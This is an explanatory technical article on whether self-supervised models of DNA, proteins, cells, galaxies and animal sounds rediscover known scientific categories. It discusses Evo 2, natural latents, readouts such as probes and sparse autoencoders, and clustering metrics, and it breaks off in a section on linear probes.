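# Self-supervised models trained on scientific data and the recovery of known natural categories

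## What it means for a model to recover a category it was never taught

Machine learning models trained on scientific data without human labels often seem to rediscover categories that scientists already use, such as protein families, species, cell types and galaxy shapes. For example, Evo 2, a DNA model from the Arc Institute (a research organisation in California) and its partners, was trained to predict the next letter in a DNA sequence. In *Finding the Tree of Life in Evo 2* (2025), researchers at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, gave Evo 2 DNA from more than 2,400 species of bacteria and measured how far apart the species were in the model's internal numerical representations. Except among the most distant pairs, these distances increased with the distances between the same species on the evolutionary tree, which the model had not been trained to predict.

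Researchers disagree about what a match between a model's groupings and known categories shows. It may show that the categories exist in nature, so that any good enough learner will find them. It may also show that people set up the study in a way that made the match likely. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing what happens between the raw data and the reported match.

### The basic terms

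Self-supervised learning is training in which the target comes from the data itself, not from a human annotator. In the same way, someone who covers a word in a newspaper and guesses it can check the guess by uncovering the word. DNA suits this kind of training because it is already a kind of text. In a lay account of Evo 2, Stanford University (2025) compares the human genome to a book of 3 billion letters, written in an alphabet of four (A, C, G and T) that stand for the chemical units of DNA. During training, the model is given a stretch of this text and assigns each of the four letters a probability of coming next. A program compares this forecast with the actual next letter, then slightly adjusts the model's internal settings so that they would have given that letter a higher probability. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues,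 describes training the larger of the model's two versions this way on 9.3 trillion letters.

Predicting the next item is one way to get a training target from the data itself. *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet* treats it as one of a family of reconstruction tasks, in which the model fills in whatever part of the input the researchers have hidden. Other methods train the model to produce similar representations of two altered views of one object, such as two crops of the same photograph.

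An embedding is the list of numbers a trained model uses to represent one input. Latitude and longitude similarly represent a city with two numbers, and plotting them puts Lyon nearer to Geneva than to Oslo. An embedding from the smaller version of Evo 2 has 4,096 numbers, too many dimensions to draw, but we can still treat it as a point in space and compute its distance from other points. None of the numbers is labeled "species". If the embedding holds information about species, it is usually spread over many of the numbers, and researchers have to look for it.

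A recovery is a measured match between structure in a model's embeddings and reference categories that nobody used as training targets. Reference categories are classes from an existing scientific classification, which researchers use to score what the model has learned. For Evo 2, the reference was the Genome Taxonomy Database (GTDB), a public classification of bacteria and archaea, the two groups of single-celled organisms without a cell nucleus. A plot in which species seem to form separate clusters is suggestive, but showing a recovery requires a numerical score and something to compare it with.

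A readout is the procedure that turns embeddings into groups that can be compared with known categories. Clustering groups points that lie close together, and nearest neighbours gives each unlabelled point the category of the closest labelled one. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained with labels to find the straight boundary that best separates the categories, while the embeddings stay fixed. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the first model's internal activity as a large number of features, only a few of them active at once. Researchers then check whether any feature corresponds to a known category. Because clustering can run without the human labels that a linear probe requires, "recovery" may mean different things in different papers.

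Researchers use a model zero-shot when they use its embeddings without further training on the task. Similarly, someone who has read a lot of French might be asked to sort anonymous French letters by author without being taught how. The alternative is fine-tuning, which trains the model further on a smaller, labelled dataset. It is unsurprising when a model fine-tuned on species labels separates species, because it was trained to do so.

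### From raw data to a match

Every recovery claim rests on the same chain of steps. The Evo 2 study shows all of them:

1. Collect data. Brixi and colleagues assembled about 8.8 trillion letters of DNA from bacteria, archaea, eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as plants, fungi and animals) and the viruses that infect bacteria.
2. Choose a training task. Theirs was to predict the next letter.
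3. Train the model. They did so in two phases, first on stretches of up to 8,192 letters and then on stretches of up to a million.
4. Take embeddings. Goodfire drew random regions of 4,000 letters from each species, about 5% of its genome, and recorded the activity at layer 24 of the model's 32 layers. The researchers kept only the second half of each region, so that the model always had at least 2,000 letters of context, and averaged the results into one point per species.
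5. Apply a readout. They linked each species to its 27 nearest neighbours and measured the distance between any two species along the shortest path through this network, much as one measures a journey by road and not as the crow flies.
6. Compare with a reference classification. The yardstick was the total length of the branches that connect two species on the GTDB tree, which reflects the number of mutational differences in 120 marker genes.

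The choices made in the analysis affect the strength of its evidence in different ways. Using random regions made the test harder, because the same gene from close relatives would have supplied nearly identical text, which gives similar embeddings whatever the model has learned. The choice of 27 did not depend on taxonomy; it was the smallest number that kept the network connected. But Goodfire chose layer 24 because probes trained to predict taxonomic groups did best there, so labels helped determine which of the model's embeddings went into the comparison. The company describes its approach as supervised. This is a reasonable way to find where a model represents information about species, but it is weaker evidence that the information would be obvious to someone who did not already have the tree.

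### Training without labels is not training without people

"No labels in training" means only that the model was not trained to predict a human classification. People may still have selected, cleaned, cropped and weighted the data beforehand, and for Evo 2 they did a good deal of this. Brixi and colleagues call their collection "highly curated". They kept one representative of each group of nearly identical eukaryotic genomes, removed short fragments, and gave additional weight to the regions around genes because this improved the model's performance on later tasks. They found those regions using gene annotations, which are themselves the product of human judgement and older software. They also left out the viruses that infect eukaryotes, as a precaution. The finished model predicts the DNA of these viruses poorly, and a model is unlikely to form good categories for anything excluded from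 its training data.

The bacterial genomes in the collection came largely from GTDB, which provides representative genomes for species as GTDB defines them. The same database therefore supplied both the bacterial genomes used to train the model and the tree Goodfire later used to score it. This overlap is a limited problem, because a list of representatives doesn't show how closely species are related, but it does mean that the training data was already divided into species by the reference's own definitions.

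In the second phase of training, Brixi and colleagues inserted a tag into the GTDB sequences every 131,000 letters, giving the organism's full lineage from domain to species. For the gut bacterium *E. coli*, the tag begins with "Bacteria" and ends with "Escherichia". The training procedure ignored the model's errors on the tags, so the model never had to predict them, and they were not targets by the definition above. But the model did read them. A tag that names a bacterium's family narrows down which letters are likely to follow, and a model that learns to use this has connected human names for lineages with patterns in DNA. Brixi and colleagues also write that Evo 2 learns without relying on explicit biological labels or annotations, which is a fair description of the prediction task but too strong for the whole procedure. Goodfire does not state whether the version it studied had gone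 through the second phase. Repeating the measurement on a version from before that phase would help show how much the tags matter.

### Two explanations of a match

If a recovery survives such checks, one explanation is that the category exists in the world and the model found it there. A species has statistical patterns throughout its genome, such as a preference for certain three-letter codons over others that encode the same amino acid. A model that can identify the kind of organism from the first thousand letters can predict the next thousand better, even if its training never mentions species. If this explanation is right, a different team using another architecture and other genomes should find much the same groups.

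The general version of this idea is the natural abstractions hypothesis, which holds that many different learners in the same world will arrive at largely the same concepts because the structure of the world favours them. Wentworth (2021), in *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, proposed that most of the high-level concepts humans use are natural in this sense. Erik, Leon and Lawrence, in *Natural Abstractions*, a summary and critique of his programme, give the example of a mouse running from a cat. The movements of the cat's individual hairs are lost before they can affect the mouse, but the cat's position and direction do affect it, so the mouse, or anything else with an interest in the cat, has reason to track those. The three authors accept that most conceivable ways of summarising the world are useless and that no sensible learner would adopt them, but they are less sure how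 far the useful ones will coincide from one learner to the next.

The other explanation is that the match comes from the chain of steps rather than from categories the model found. Researchers may collect the data with the known categories in mind, try several layers and readouts, and tell a clustering program how many groups to look for. Each choice may be sensible, but together they can steer the result towards the known categories without anyone intending it. The reference may not be independent of the data either. GTDB's tree is itself a summary of DNA sequences, so a match between it and a DNA model is a match between two summaries of DNA.

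Good prediction does not establish that a model has recovered a category. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) starts from the observation that two models can make identical predictions while their internal structures differ radically. Its theorems concern when one learner's hidden variables can be translated into another's. When several internal structures would predict equally well, the researcher's choice of readout partly determines which one is found.

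Both explanations can be true of the same result. The branching of the tree of life may be a fact about descent, while taxonomists decide by convention which level of branching to call an order and which to call a family. A model may still represent the branching even though the choice of layer inflated its score.

The essay *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* takes a position in between, using an analogy from biology. Sharks and dolphins have similar bodies because both have to move fast through water, not because they inherited the shape from a common ancestor. Squid are under the same pressure, but they have no spine and look nothing like either. On this view, learners converge when they share data and pressures, and the convergence can be real but still break down when the architecture or the training changes. Agreement between similar learners would then not be enough to show that a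 category belongs to the world. One reply to the essay objects that there is less of a contrast between reflecting shared pressures and reflecting the world if every learner faces those pressures, namely to predict well and to use little time and memory. That seems right, but it is hard to show that a particular match depends on those pressures alone and not also on shared data.

If the world determines which concepts a mind forms, then independently built minds, including AI systems, should share many of our concepts. But if the overlap comes mostly from shared data and researchers' choices, it may disappear when those change.

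### Five kinds of data

The evidence comes from five fields. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string in a twenty-letter alphabet. They group proteins into families by common ancestry and into folds by three-dimensional shape. A genome is an organism's complete DNA, and its reference categories are species and the larger groups that contain them. A single-cell profile records how active each gene is in one cell, and biologists sort these profiles into cell types, such as neurons or muscle cells. Astronomers classify telescope images of galaxies by shape, and the best-known classes are spirals and ellipticals. In recordings of animal sounds, the same call can be sorted by call type, individual or species.

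## Why predicting data can produce categories

Most models of proteins, genomes, cells, galaxies and animal sounds learn from one of three training tasks. None of these tasks uses category labels, but a model can perform better on each of them by inferring categories from the data.

### Three training tasks

In masked prediction, a program hides some items of an input, such as a few amino acids in a protein, and the model estimates them from the remaining items on both sides. For each hidden position, it assigns a probability to each of the twenty amino acids. Its loss, the number that training is designed to reduce, is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct amino acid. With base-2 logarithms, a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.15 bits, and a blind guess of one in twenty gives 4.3 bits.

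Next-item prediction, the task of Evo 2, has the same loss, but the model sees only what comes before the target.

Both tasks work best when there is a short list of possible answers. DNA and proteins have such a list, but the possible contents of a missing piece of a photograph are too many to list. Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues point out in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (2021) that predictive methods therefore do not carry over easily to images, where researchers often compare embeddings instead.

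Contrastive learning, which works with two altered views of each object, is the best-known way of doing so. Training pulls the embeddings of the two views together and pushes the embeddings of different objects apart. The loss for one view is

$$\ell = -\log \frac{\exp(s(z,z^+)/\tau)}{\exp(s(z,z^+)/\tau)+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp(s(z,z_k^-)/\tau)}$$

Here $z$ is the embedding of one view of an object (the anchor), $z^+$ is the embedding of the other view of the same object, and $z_1^-$ to $z_K^-$ are embeddings of views of $K$ other objects. The function $s$ measures similarity, usually as the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The exponential makes every score positive, so the fraction lies between 0 and 1. A lower temperature $\tau$ magnifies differences in similarity. For example, if $K = 2$ and the anchor has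 a similarity of 0.8 to $z^+$ and 0 to both $z_1^-$ and $z_2^-$, the fraction is 0.71 at a temperature of 0.5 and above 0.999 at a temperature of 0.1.

The model must identify which of $K+1$ candidates shows the same object as the anchor. The incorrect candidates are essential because, without them, the model could satisfy the similarity requirement by giving every object the same embedding.

Kataoka, Nagano and Oizumi (2025), in *Exploring internal representation of self-supervised networks*, trained a network in this way on small photographs of everyday things. The alterations included crops that kept as little as 8% of the image, mirror flips, colour shifts and occasional conversion to greyscale. They then tested the network on kinds of object absent from its training data, giving it ten examples of each. The kinds it tended to confuse formed groups that resembled human semantic categories.

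### A worked example with two classes

Suppose that objects come in two equally common classes, A and B, and that every object has many features, each either 1 or 0. In class A each feature equals 1 with probability 0.9, and in class B with probability 0.1. Within a class, the features are independent. A model that has not been told about the classes sees some features of an object and predicts a hidden one.

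Before the model has seen any features, it estimates the probability that the hidden feature is 1 as 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.50. One observed 1 makes class A nine times as likely as class B, so the estimate rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. A second 1 makes A 81 times as likely as B and raises the estimate to 0.89. More 1s bring it closer to 0.90 but never past it. If the second feature is a 0 instead, the two observations cancel and the estimate returns to 0.50.

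In general the best estimate is $0.1+0.8q$, where $q$ is the probability of class A given the features seen so far. Subtracting 0.1 from a perfect predictor's estimate and dividing by 0.8 gives $q$, so the model cannot predict perfectly unless its output encodes the probability of each class. Such a quantity is called a *belief state*, which *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) defines as a summary of the past that is as good as the whole past for predicting the future.

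Inferring the class also helps a model in contrastive learning, provided the two views show different features. Two features of the same object agree 82% of the time, compared with 50% for two features of different objects. Only the class connects the views, so a model has to use it to pair them better than chance.

The argument so far concerns an ideal learner. Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) report the closest test on real networks in *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*. They trained 45 very small transformers (the type of network behind most language models), with 4,051 adjustable numbers each, on shuffled triplets of symbols. One symbol in each triplet stood for a common cause and the other two for its effects, which matched the cause with probability 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9 depending on the alphabet. The 0.9 setting is the example above with two features. For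 one alphabet, the training never required a model to predict the cause after both effects.

The models still named the cause fairly well. Partway through the network, their internal state recorded only which value of the cause the evidence favoured, or neither if the effects disagreed. A later rescaling step strengthened this signal when two effects agreed, but not enough to give the exact answer for the untrained combination. When Mohammadpour and Franke directly shifted the internal state along the direction that encoded the favoured value, the predictions of the cause and the unseen effect moved together, much as Bayes's rule for updating probabilities requires. This is better evidence than reading out the state alone, because it shows that the network uses that state. However, the cause had its own symbols and often appeared in the training data, so the class did have a name in this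 experiment.

In other studies, models are not shown the hidden variable behind their training data. In *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025), Shai and colleagues trained transformers on sequences from processes that move among unseen states, and a linear readout of the networks' activity could recover the probabilities of those states. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) reports a similar recovery for a variable with eight states behind more realistic text, though the model's estimates were noisier than an ideal observer's. A control model trained on data where the eight states appeared just as often, but which had not learned how one state constrains the next, scored only about 0.08 lower in R², the share of variation that a readout explains. The recovery therefore depended mostly on familiarity with the states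 rather than knowledge of the process that links them.

A model may also get most of the benefit without accumulating evidence. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) uses a baseline predictor that takes only the most recent symbols as input. In the two-class example, a model that remembered only the last two features would reach 0.89 out of a possible 0.90 whenever both were 1. It would fall far short of the maximum only in the 18% of cases where the two features differ. Training a model to predict well encourages it to infer the class, but this incentive can become weak long before the inference is complete.

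### Natural latents

The example shows why one learner would infer the class. Whether a second learner, with quite different internal variables, must have something that corresponds to it is a separate matter, and Wentworth and Lorell prove a theorem about it. Split the data into two parts, $X_1$ and $X_2$, such as two halves of the list of features or two distant stretches of a genome. A hidden variable $\Lambda$ is a natural latent over the two parts if it meets two conditions:

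- Mediation: $P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda)$. To someone who knows $\Lambda$, one part gives no further information about the other.
- Redundancy: $\Lambda=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2)$ for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$. Either part alone is enough to work out $\Lambda$.

Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. A thermometer in any region gives the temperature of the whole gas, and that temperature is the only information two well-separated regions share.

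Their theorem concerns two learners, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$ and whose hidden variables both satisfy mediation. Alice's variable is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent. The "if" part holds because Bob's variable carries everything that $X_1$ and $X_2$ share. Alice's variable can be computed from either part, so it belongs to what they share, and Bob's variable must determine it. For the "only if" part, Bob could use $X_1$ itself as his hidden variable, since it satisfies mediation, so Alice's must be computable from $X_1$. He could also use $X_2$, so hers must be computable from $X_2$ as well, which is the redundancy condition. If both learners have natural latents, each variable determines the other.

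Real data never meet such conditions exactly, and the theorem allows for this:

$$H(\Lambda_A\mid\Lambda_B)\le\varepsilon_{\text{med}}+2\,\varepsilon_{\text{red}}$$

The left side is the uncertainty, in bits, that remains about Alice's variable for someone who knows Bob's. The first error measures how far Bob's variable falls short of mediation, and the second measures how much uncertainty about Alice's variable remains after seeing only one part. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. The second batch almost always shows which side came up more often in the first, with an average remaining uncertainty of 0.058 bits. Someone who knows the coin's bias therefore has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often.

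The class in the two-class example satisfies mediation exactly, because the features are independent within a class. How well it satisfies redundancy depends on how many features each part contains:

| Features in each part | Uncertainty about the class from one part (bits) | Bound on translation error (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.469 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 0.138 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.043 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.003 | 0.005 |

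The class carries only 1 bit in total, so the guarantee is nearly worthless with one feature on each side but very strong with ten. For a biased die, Wentworth and Lorell likewise recommend grouping 1,000 rolls into two blocks of 500 instead of treating them as 1,000 separate observations.

Recoveries depend mainly on half of the theorem, which requires only that a human category be redundant, meaning that it can be identified from either of two parts of the data. If someone can identify a bacterium's species from either of two stretches of its DNA, then any variable that accounts for everything the stretches share must also determine the species. The species itself need not account for everything they share, and probably doesn't, since both stretches also carry traces of the particular strain.

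However, the theorem does not limit how hard it is to extract Alice's concept from Bob's hidden variable. Bob could use the raw data as his hidden variable, and he would then have Alice's concept only in the sense that the raw data contain it. The theorem also assumes that the learner's variables satisfy mediation, which researchers would have to test for the embeddings of a trained network.

### What the natural abstractions hypothesis adds

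Under the theorem, one learner can translate the other's concept if a natural latent exists and the learners meet the assumptions. The natural abstractions hypothesis adds three empirical claims that could turn out to be false: that the world contains many such variables at the scale people care about, that ordinary learners come to represent them, and that human categories are mostly among them.

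The first could fail because, as Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge, a dataset may have no natural latent at all. They support the second with two intuitions, which they do not prove. A natural latent is the smallest variable that accounts for what the parts share, so it should suit a learner with limited capacity. It is also the largest variable that can be inferred from each part alone, so it should suit a learner that must cope when any one input is missing or corrupted. They also cite evidence that separately trained networks develop similar internals, including the work behind the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that models are converging on one shared representation.

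The third assumption matters most for the sciences, and it could be false even if the other two are true. For example, every good DNA model might learn the same lineages, but those lineages might group organisms differently from the official species list.

### Artefacts meet the same conditions

The mathematics is the same for a species and for a fault in the equipment. Suppose that two instruments each recorded half of the objects in the example, regardless of class, and that the choice of instrument affects a second set of features in the same 0.9 and 0.1 pattern. The calculation is then the same with "instrument" in place of "class". Either half of the data reveals the instrument, so a variable that captures everything the halves share must include it. A batch effect that affects many genes in a cell has this form, and so does the blur that a telescope adds to every part of an image.

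The artefact may even improve prediction more than the class does. Suppose the class moves its features only to 0.6 and 0.4. A model that knew the class for certain would then save 0.03 bits on each of those features, while one that knew the instrument would save 0.53 bits on each feature the instrument affects. Training rewards a pattern in proportion to how much it improves prediction, regardless of which pattern interests a biologist. Models should therefore learn to distinguish laboratories and telescopes as well as cell types and galaxy shapes, and a study that looks only for the natural categories will miss this.

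One remedy follows from the redundancy condition. If $X_1$ is an image of a galaxy from one telescope and $X_2$ is an image of the same galaxy from another telescope picked at random, then both images show the galaxy's shape, but neither shows which telescope took the other.

### Inferring a class without arranging objects by it

Clustering and nearest neighbours depend on distances between embeddings, and good prediction does not determine those distances. For example, an embedding might have two numbers, where the first is +1 for class A and −1 for class B, and the second is +1 for one laboratory and −1 for another. If we multiply the second number by ten and divide its weight in the model's output layer by ten, every prediction stays the same. Objects that differ only in class are still 2 apart, but objects that differ only in laboratory are now 20 apart instead of 2, so a clustering program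 asked for two groups will return the laboratories. A linear probe trained on class labels can find the class in either version.

*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) gives the general rule for models whose last step works this way. If two models make identical predictions, and their embeddings and output vectors use all the available dimensions, then an invertible linear map (a reversible mixture of rotating, stretching and shearing) turns one model's embeddings into the other's. The paper also proves that nearly identical predictions guarantee much less. In its example, each model is almost certain of its answer for every input and the two models nearly always agree, but their clusters have different neighbours, and no linear map turns one arrangement into the other. Image classifiers that the team trained to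 similar accuracy showed a similar mismatch. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) obtains a guarantee by using a stricter test of agreement, which compares the models' logits, the raw scores behind the probabilities.

In practice, distances between embeddings are often meaningful. *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (2026) describes a model trained to predict the next symbol in an artificial language of 48 symbols with built-in groups of synonyms. The distance between two symbols' embeddings correlated highly with how much their typical contexts differed. In synthetic experiments by Nielsen and colleagues, wider networks arrived at more similar embeddings. Training therefore seems to have tendencies that the loss does not impose, but these tendencies have to be measured case by case.

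The direction that encodes a category can also vary from one context to another. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, study objects with a shape and a colour, and compare the direction that separates squares from circles among red objects with the same direction among blue ones. In a simplified network they solve for $\alpha$, the cosine of the angle between the two directions at the end of training:

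$$\alpha=\frac{1-\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}{1+\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}$$

Here $\nu_x$ is the strength of the interaction between shape and colour in the inputs, relative to the strength of shape itself, and $\nu_y$ is the same ratio in the training targets. If both are 0.25, $\alpha$ is 0.6. With clean human labels for shape, $\nu_y$ is zero and the directions line up perfectly. Self-supervised targets come from the data, so their $\nu_y$ may not be zero. A probe for cell type that works on one tissue may therefore do worse on another, even though the embeddings of both contain the cell type.

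### Alterations fix what the model ignores

In contrastive learning, people influence the outcome more directly, because they choose the alterations. Von Kügelgen and colleagues call whatever the alterations always leave unchanged "content" and whatever they may change "style". They prove that, under idealised assumptions, a model trained to match altered views while spreading its embeddings out as evenly as possible will keep all of the content and none of the style. The contrastive loss approaches this objective as the number of wrong answers grows. What counts as content therefore depends on the researcher's choice of alterations. If they randomly change colour, colour is style, and the model learns to disregard it even where it distinguishes two species. Von Kügelgen and colleagues accept that using human knowledge to choose alterations is arguably a weak form of supervision.

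They tested this on computer-generated images of seven kinds of object, including a teapot, a hare and a dragon, with known positions, rotations and colours. When small crops were the only alteration, a linear probe scored 0.14 on the kind of object, no better than guessing. A second readout recovered the background colour perfectly, since that colour is the easiest way to tell that two small crops come from the same picture. Adding colour distortion removed that shortcut, and the score for the kind of object rose to 1.00. The alterations never changed the kind of object in either experiment, so in theory it was content both times, but the network learned it only when it could no longer rely on background colour.

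Style does not always vanish. In numerical simulations where all the variables were independent, a readout recovered almost none of the style (an R² of 0.07). The R² rose to 0.37 when the style variables were correlated with one another and so were the content variables, and to 0.80 when style also depended on content. An artefact that is more common in one class than in another can survive alterations meant to remove it. Astronomers who rotate galaxy images are choosing to treat orientation as style, and they have good physical grounds, since a galaxy's orientation on the sky depends on the viewpoint.

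A second theory explains how training a model to match views of the same object can also bring together different objects that were never paired in training. *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss* (HaoChen, Wei and colleagues, 2021) describes a network in which each point is a possible altered view, and two views are linked if a single original could have produced both. Two very different French bulldogs share no view, but a chain of intermediate bulldogs connects them, while hardly any chains lead from a dog to a cat. HaoChen and colleagues prove that a variant of the contrastive loss performs a form of spectral clustering on this network, a classical method for finding groups with many links inside them and few between them. They bound the error of a linear probe on the resulting embeddings by roughly $\alpha/\rho^2$, where $\alpha$ (unrelated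 to the cosine above) is the rate at which even the best classifier would mistake the class of an altered view, and $\rho$ measures how hard it is to split any one cluster in two. The bound requires the embedding to have more than twice as many dimensions as there are clusters.

Stronger alterations add links, which can join the scattered members of a class but can also join different classes. Whoever chooses the alterations therefore helps to decide the boundaries between clusters. If the network falls into ten separate clusters, say ten breeds of cat and dog, the guarantee also applies equally to all 511 ways of sorting them into two groups, and "dogs against cats" is only one of these. A probe that finds dogs in such a model shows that the breeds are separate, but not that the model has grouped them into dogs.

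## How categories are read out of a model and scored

Of the four readouts introduced earlier, clustering depends least on labels, followed by nearest-neighbour retrieval, sparse autoencoders and linear probes. When a readout depends less on labels, a match with the known categories is stronger evidence that the model itself groups objects that way.

### Four readouts

Clustering takes embeddings alone and returns a group number for each object. The best-known method, k-means, starts with $k$ provisional centres, assigns each object to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its objects and repeats until nothing changes. Researchers use the reference labels mainly to score the result. But k-means also needs the number of clusters as an input (see *Clustering*, in the guide to the scikit-learn software library), and researchers often take this number from the reference classification.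 In *ProtSent*, for example, Ofer, Perets and colleagues (2026) clustered 2,207 protein domains (the compact units that make up proteins) into 917 groups because the reference has 917 families. This choice settles how finely to divide the data, which is much of what taxonomists argue about. A match with the reference is more convincing if it holds over a range of values of $k$.

Nearest-neighbour retrieval ranks labelled objects by how close their embeddings are to that of each query. The researcher only looks up the labels and doesn't use them to adjust anything. Recall@1 is the share of queries whose closest neighbour belongs to the right category, and precision at 10 is the share of correct objects among the first ten. The highest possible score can be well below 1. In the protein benchmark just mentioned, many families are so small that even a perfect model would reach a precision at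 10 of only 0.516. Retrieval also tests only the immediate surroundings of each object, so a category split into twenty separate groups could get a perfect Recall@1 even if a clustering program failed to recover it.

A sparse autoencoder trains without labels, but researchers then use labels to search its features for matches. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) applied one to ESM-2, a protein model trained by masked prediction. The autoencoder expanded the 320 numbers for each amino acid into 10,240 features, which they compared with 433 kinds of annotation from Swiss-Prot, a curated protein database. They tried five thresholds for turning each feature into an on/off signal and kept the best. Each annotation was therefore compared with 51,200 combinations of feature and threshold, enough for some to match by chance. To guard against this, they picked the best feature for each annotation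 on 25,000 proteins and scored it on another 25,000.

A linear probe gets the most help from labels, which set the weight it gives to every number in the embedding. For a 4,096-number embedding from Evo 2, a two-class probe has 4,096 weights and an offset to adjust. It can therefore find a category that hardly affects the distances between objects, as in the earlier example of the two laboratories.

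The choice of readout can reverse a comparison between models. Ofer and colleagues further trained several protein models to bring the embeddings of related proteins closer together. Clustering and retrieval improved, but linear probes did worse on most tasks than they had on the original embeddings.

### Scoring a grouping

The adjusted Rand index compares two groupings by counting pairs of objects. Let $S$ be the number of pairs that are together in both groupings, $P$ the number together in the reference, $Q$ the number together in the clustering and $n$ the number of objects. Then

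$$\text{ARI}=\frac{S-E}{\tfrac12(P+Q)-E},\qquad E=\frac{PQ}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Here $E$ is the value of $S$ to expect if someone shuffled the objects among the clusters at random.

Suppose that ten objects belong to two classes of five, A and B, and that a program returns one cluster with four As and one B and another with one A and four Bs. The clusters are 80% pure, meaning 80% of objects belong to the majority class of their cluster. Of the 45 possible pairs of objects, 20 share a class, 20 share a cluster, and 12 share both. The number expected to share both by chance is 20 × 20 / 45 = 8.9, so the adjusted Rand index (ARI) is (12 − 8.9) / (20 − 8.9) = 0.28. The ARI is much lower than the purity because it corrects for chance, and about one in five random splits into two groups of five does at least as well as this clustering.

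Normalized mutual information measures how much one grouping reveals about the other:

$$\text{NMI}=\frac{I(C;G)}{\tfrac12\,[H(C)+H(G)]},\qquad I(C;G)=\sum_{i,j}p_{ij}\log_2\frac{p_{ij}}{p_i\,p_j}$$

$H(C)$ and $H(G)$ are the entropies of the clustering and the reference, which measure in bits how uncertain an object's group is when nothing else is known about the object. $p_{ij}$ is the share of objects in both cluster $i$ and class $j$, and $p_i$ and $p_j$ are the shares in cluster $i$ and in class $j$. Dividing by the average of the two entropies is the most common convention.

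Now suppose the program puts each of the ten objects in its own cluster. No two objects share a cluster, so $S$ and $E$ are both zero and the ARI is zero. But anyone who knows an object's cluster also knows its class, so the mutual information is 1 bit, the most it can be. The clustering has an entropy of 3.32 bits and the reference has 1 bit. The mean of the two is 2.16 bits, so the NMI is 1 / 2.16 = 0.46.

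| Clusters | Purity | ARI | NMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 A; 5 B | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 A; 2 A; 3 B; 2 B | 100% | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| 4 A + 1 B; 1 A + 4 B | 80% | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 3 A + 2 B; 2 A + 3 B | 60% | −0.08 | 0.03 |
| Ten single objects | 100% | 0.00 | 0.46 |

NMI overrates fine partitions: it scores a program that leaves each of ten objects in its own cluster above one that puts eight of the ten in the right place. Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman (2023), in *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection*, trace the problem to the usual formula, which leaves out the information in the table of clusters against classes. Someone who knew only that each object had its own cluster would still need that full table to work out the classes. One remedy, adjusted mutual information, subtracts the average score of random groupings with the same cluster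 sizes. Every way of placing the ten objects in ten single clusters gives 1 bit of mutual information, so the adjusted score is zero.

The bias is large when categories are small and numerous. If the 917 protein families were all the same size, giving each domain its own cluster would yield an NMI of 0.94. The smallest untuned model in *ProtSent* could therefore score 0.823 on NMI but only 0.054 on ARI.

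ARI also penalizes a clustering for being finer than the reference, even when the clustering contains no mistakes. The second row of the table only divides the reference categories into smaller groups, yet its ARI is less than half the maximum. If those four clusters were real subtypes, the low ARI would reflect a coarse reference rather than a bad model.

Silhouette width measures how well separated the groups are. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, define it for an object $i$ as

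$$s(i)=\frac{b(i)-a(i)}{\max\{a(i),b(i)\}}$$

where $a(i)$ is the average distance to the other members of its own group and $b(i)$ is the average distance to the members of the nearest other group. The average over all objects runs from −1 to 1, and values near zero mean that the groups barely separate. Researchers can calculate it for the reference categories directly, without running a clustering program.

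However, a category can be present in an embedding even when its silhouette is low. In that two-number embedding, with many objects spread evenly over the four combinations of class and laboratory, the silhouette is 0.59 whether the objects are grouped by class or by laboratory. Multiplying the laboratory number by ten, which left every prediction unchanged, lowers the silhouette for class to 0.10 and raises the one for laboratory to 0.95.

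For sparse-autoencoder features, the usual score is F1, which combines precision (the share of the feature's activations that fall inside the annotation) and recall (the share of the annotation that the feature finds):

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

One feature in *InterPLM* is active at two positions in a family of enzyme domains that are hundreds of amino acids long. Its precision is perfect, but it covers only 1.1% of the annotated amino acids, which gives an F1 of 0.02. Simon and Zou therefore count recall by domain, giving a feature full credit for a domain if it is active anywhere inside it. The same feature's F1 then rises to 1.0. This rule is sensible for features that are more specific than the annotations, but a feature can have an F1 near 1 without marking the whole annotated region.

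Other studies use a looser criterion. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) analyses Geneformer, a single-cell model, and treats a feature as annotated if it has at least one statistically significant association with an entry in any of five biological databases. By this standard, 52.4% of the 82,525 features are annotated. A significant association only has to exceed chance, so this percentage isn't comparable with a count of features that have a high F1.

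### Probes and arbitrary labels

A linear probe can succeed on labels that mean nothing if there are enough dimensions and few enough examples. Thomas Cover showed in 1965 that, for $n$ points in $d$ dimensions with no accidental alignments (such as three points on one line), the number of two-class labellings that a flat boundary can separate is

$$2\sum_{k=0}^{d}\binom{n-1}{k}$$

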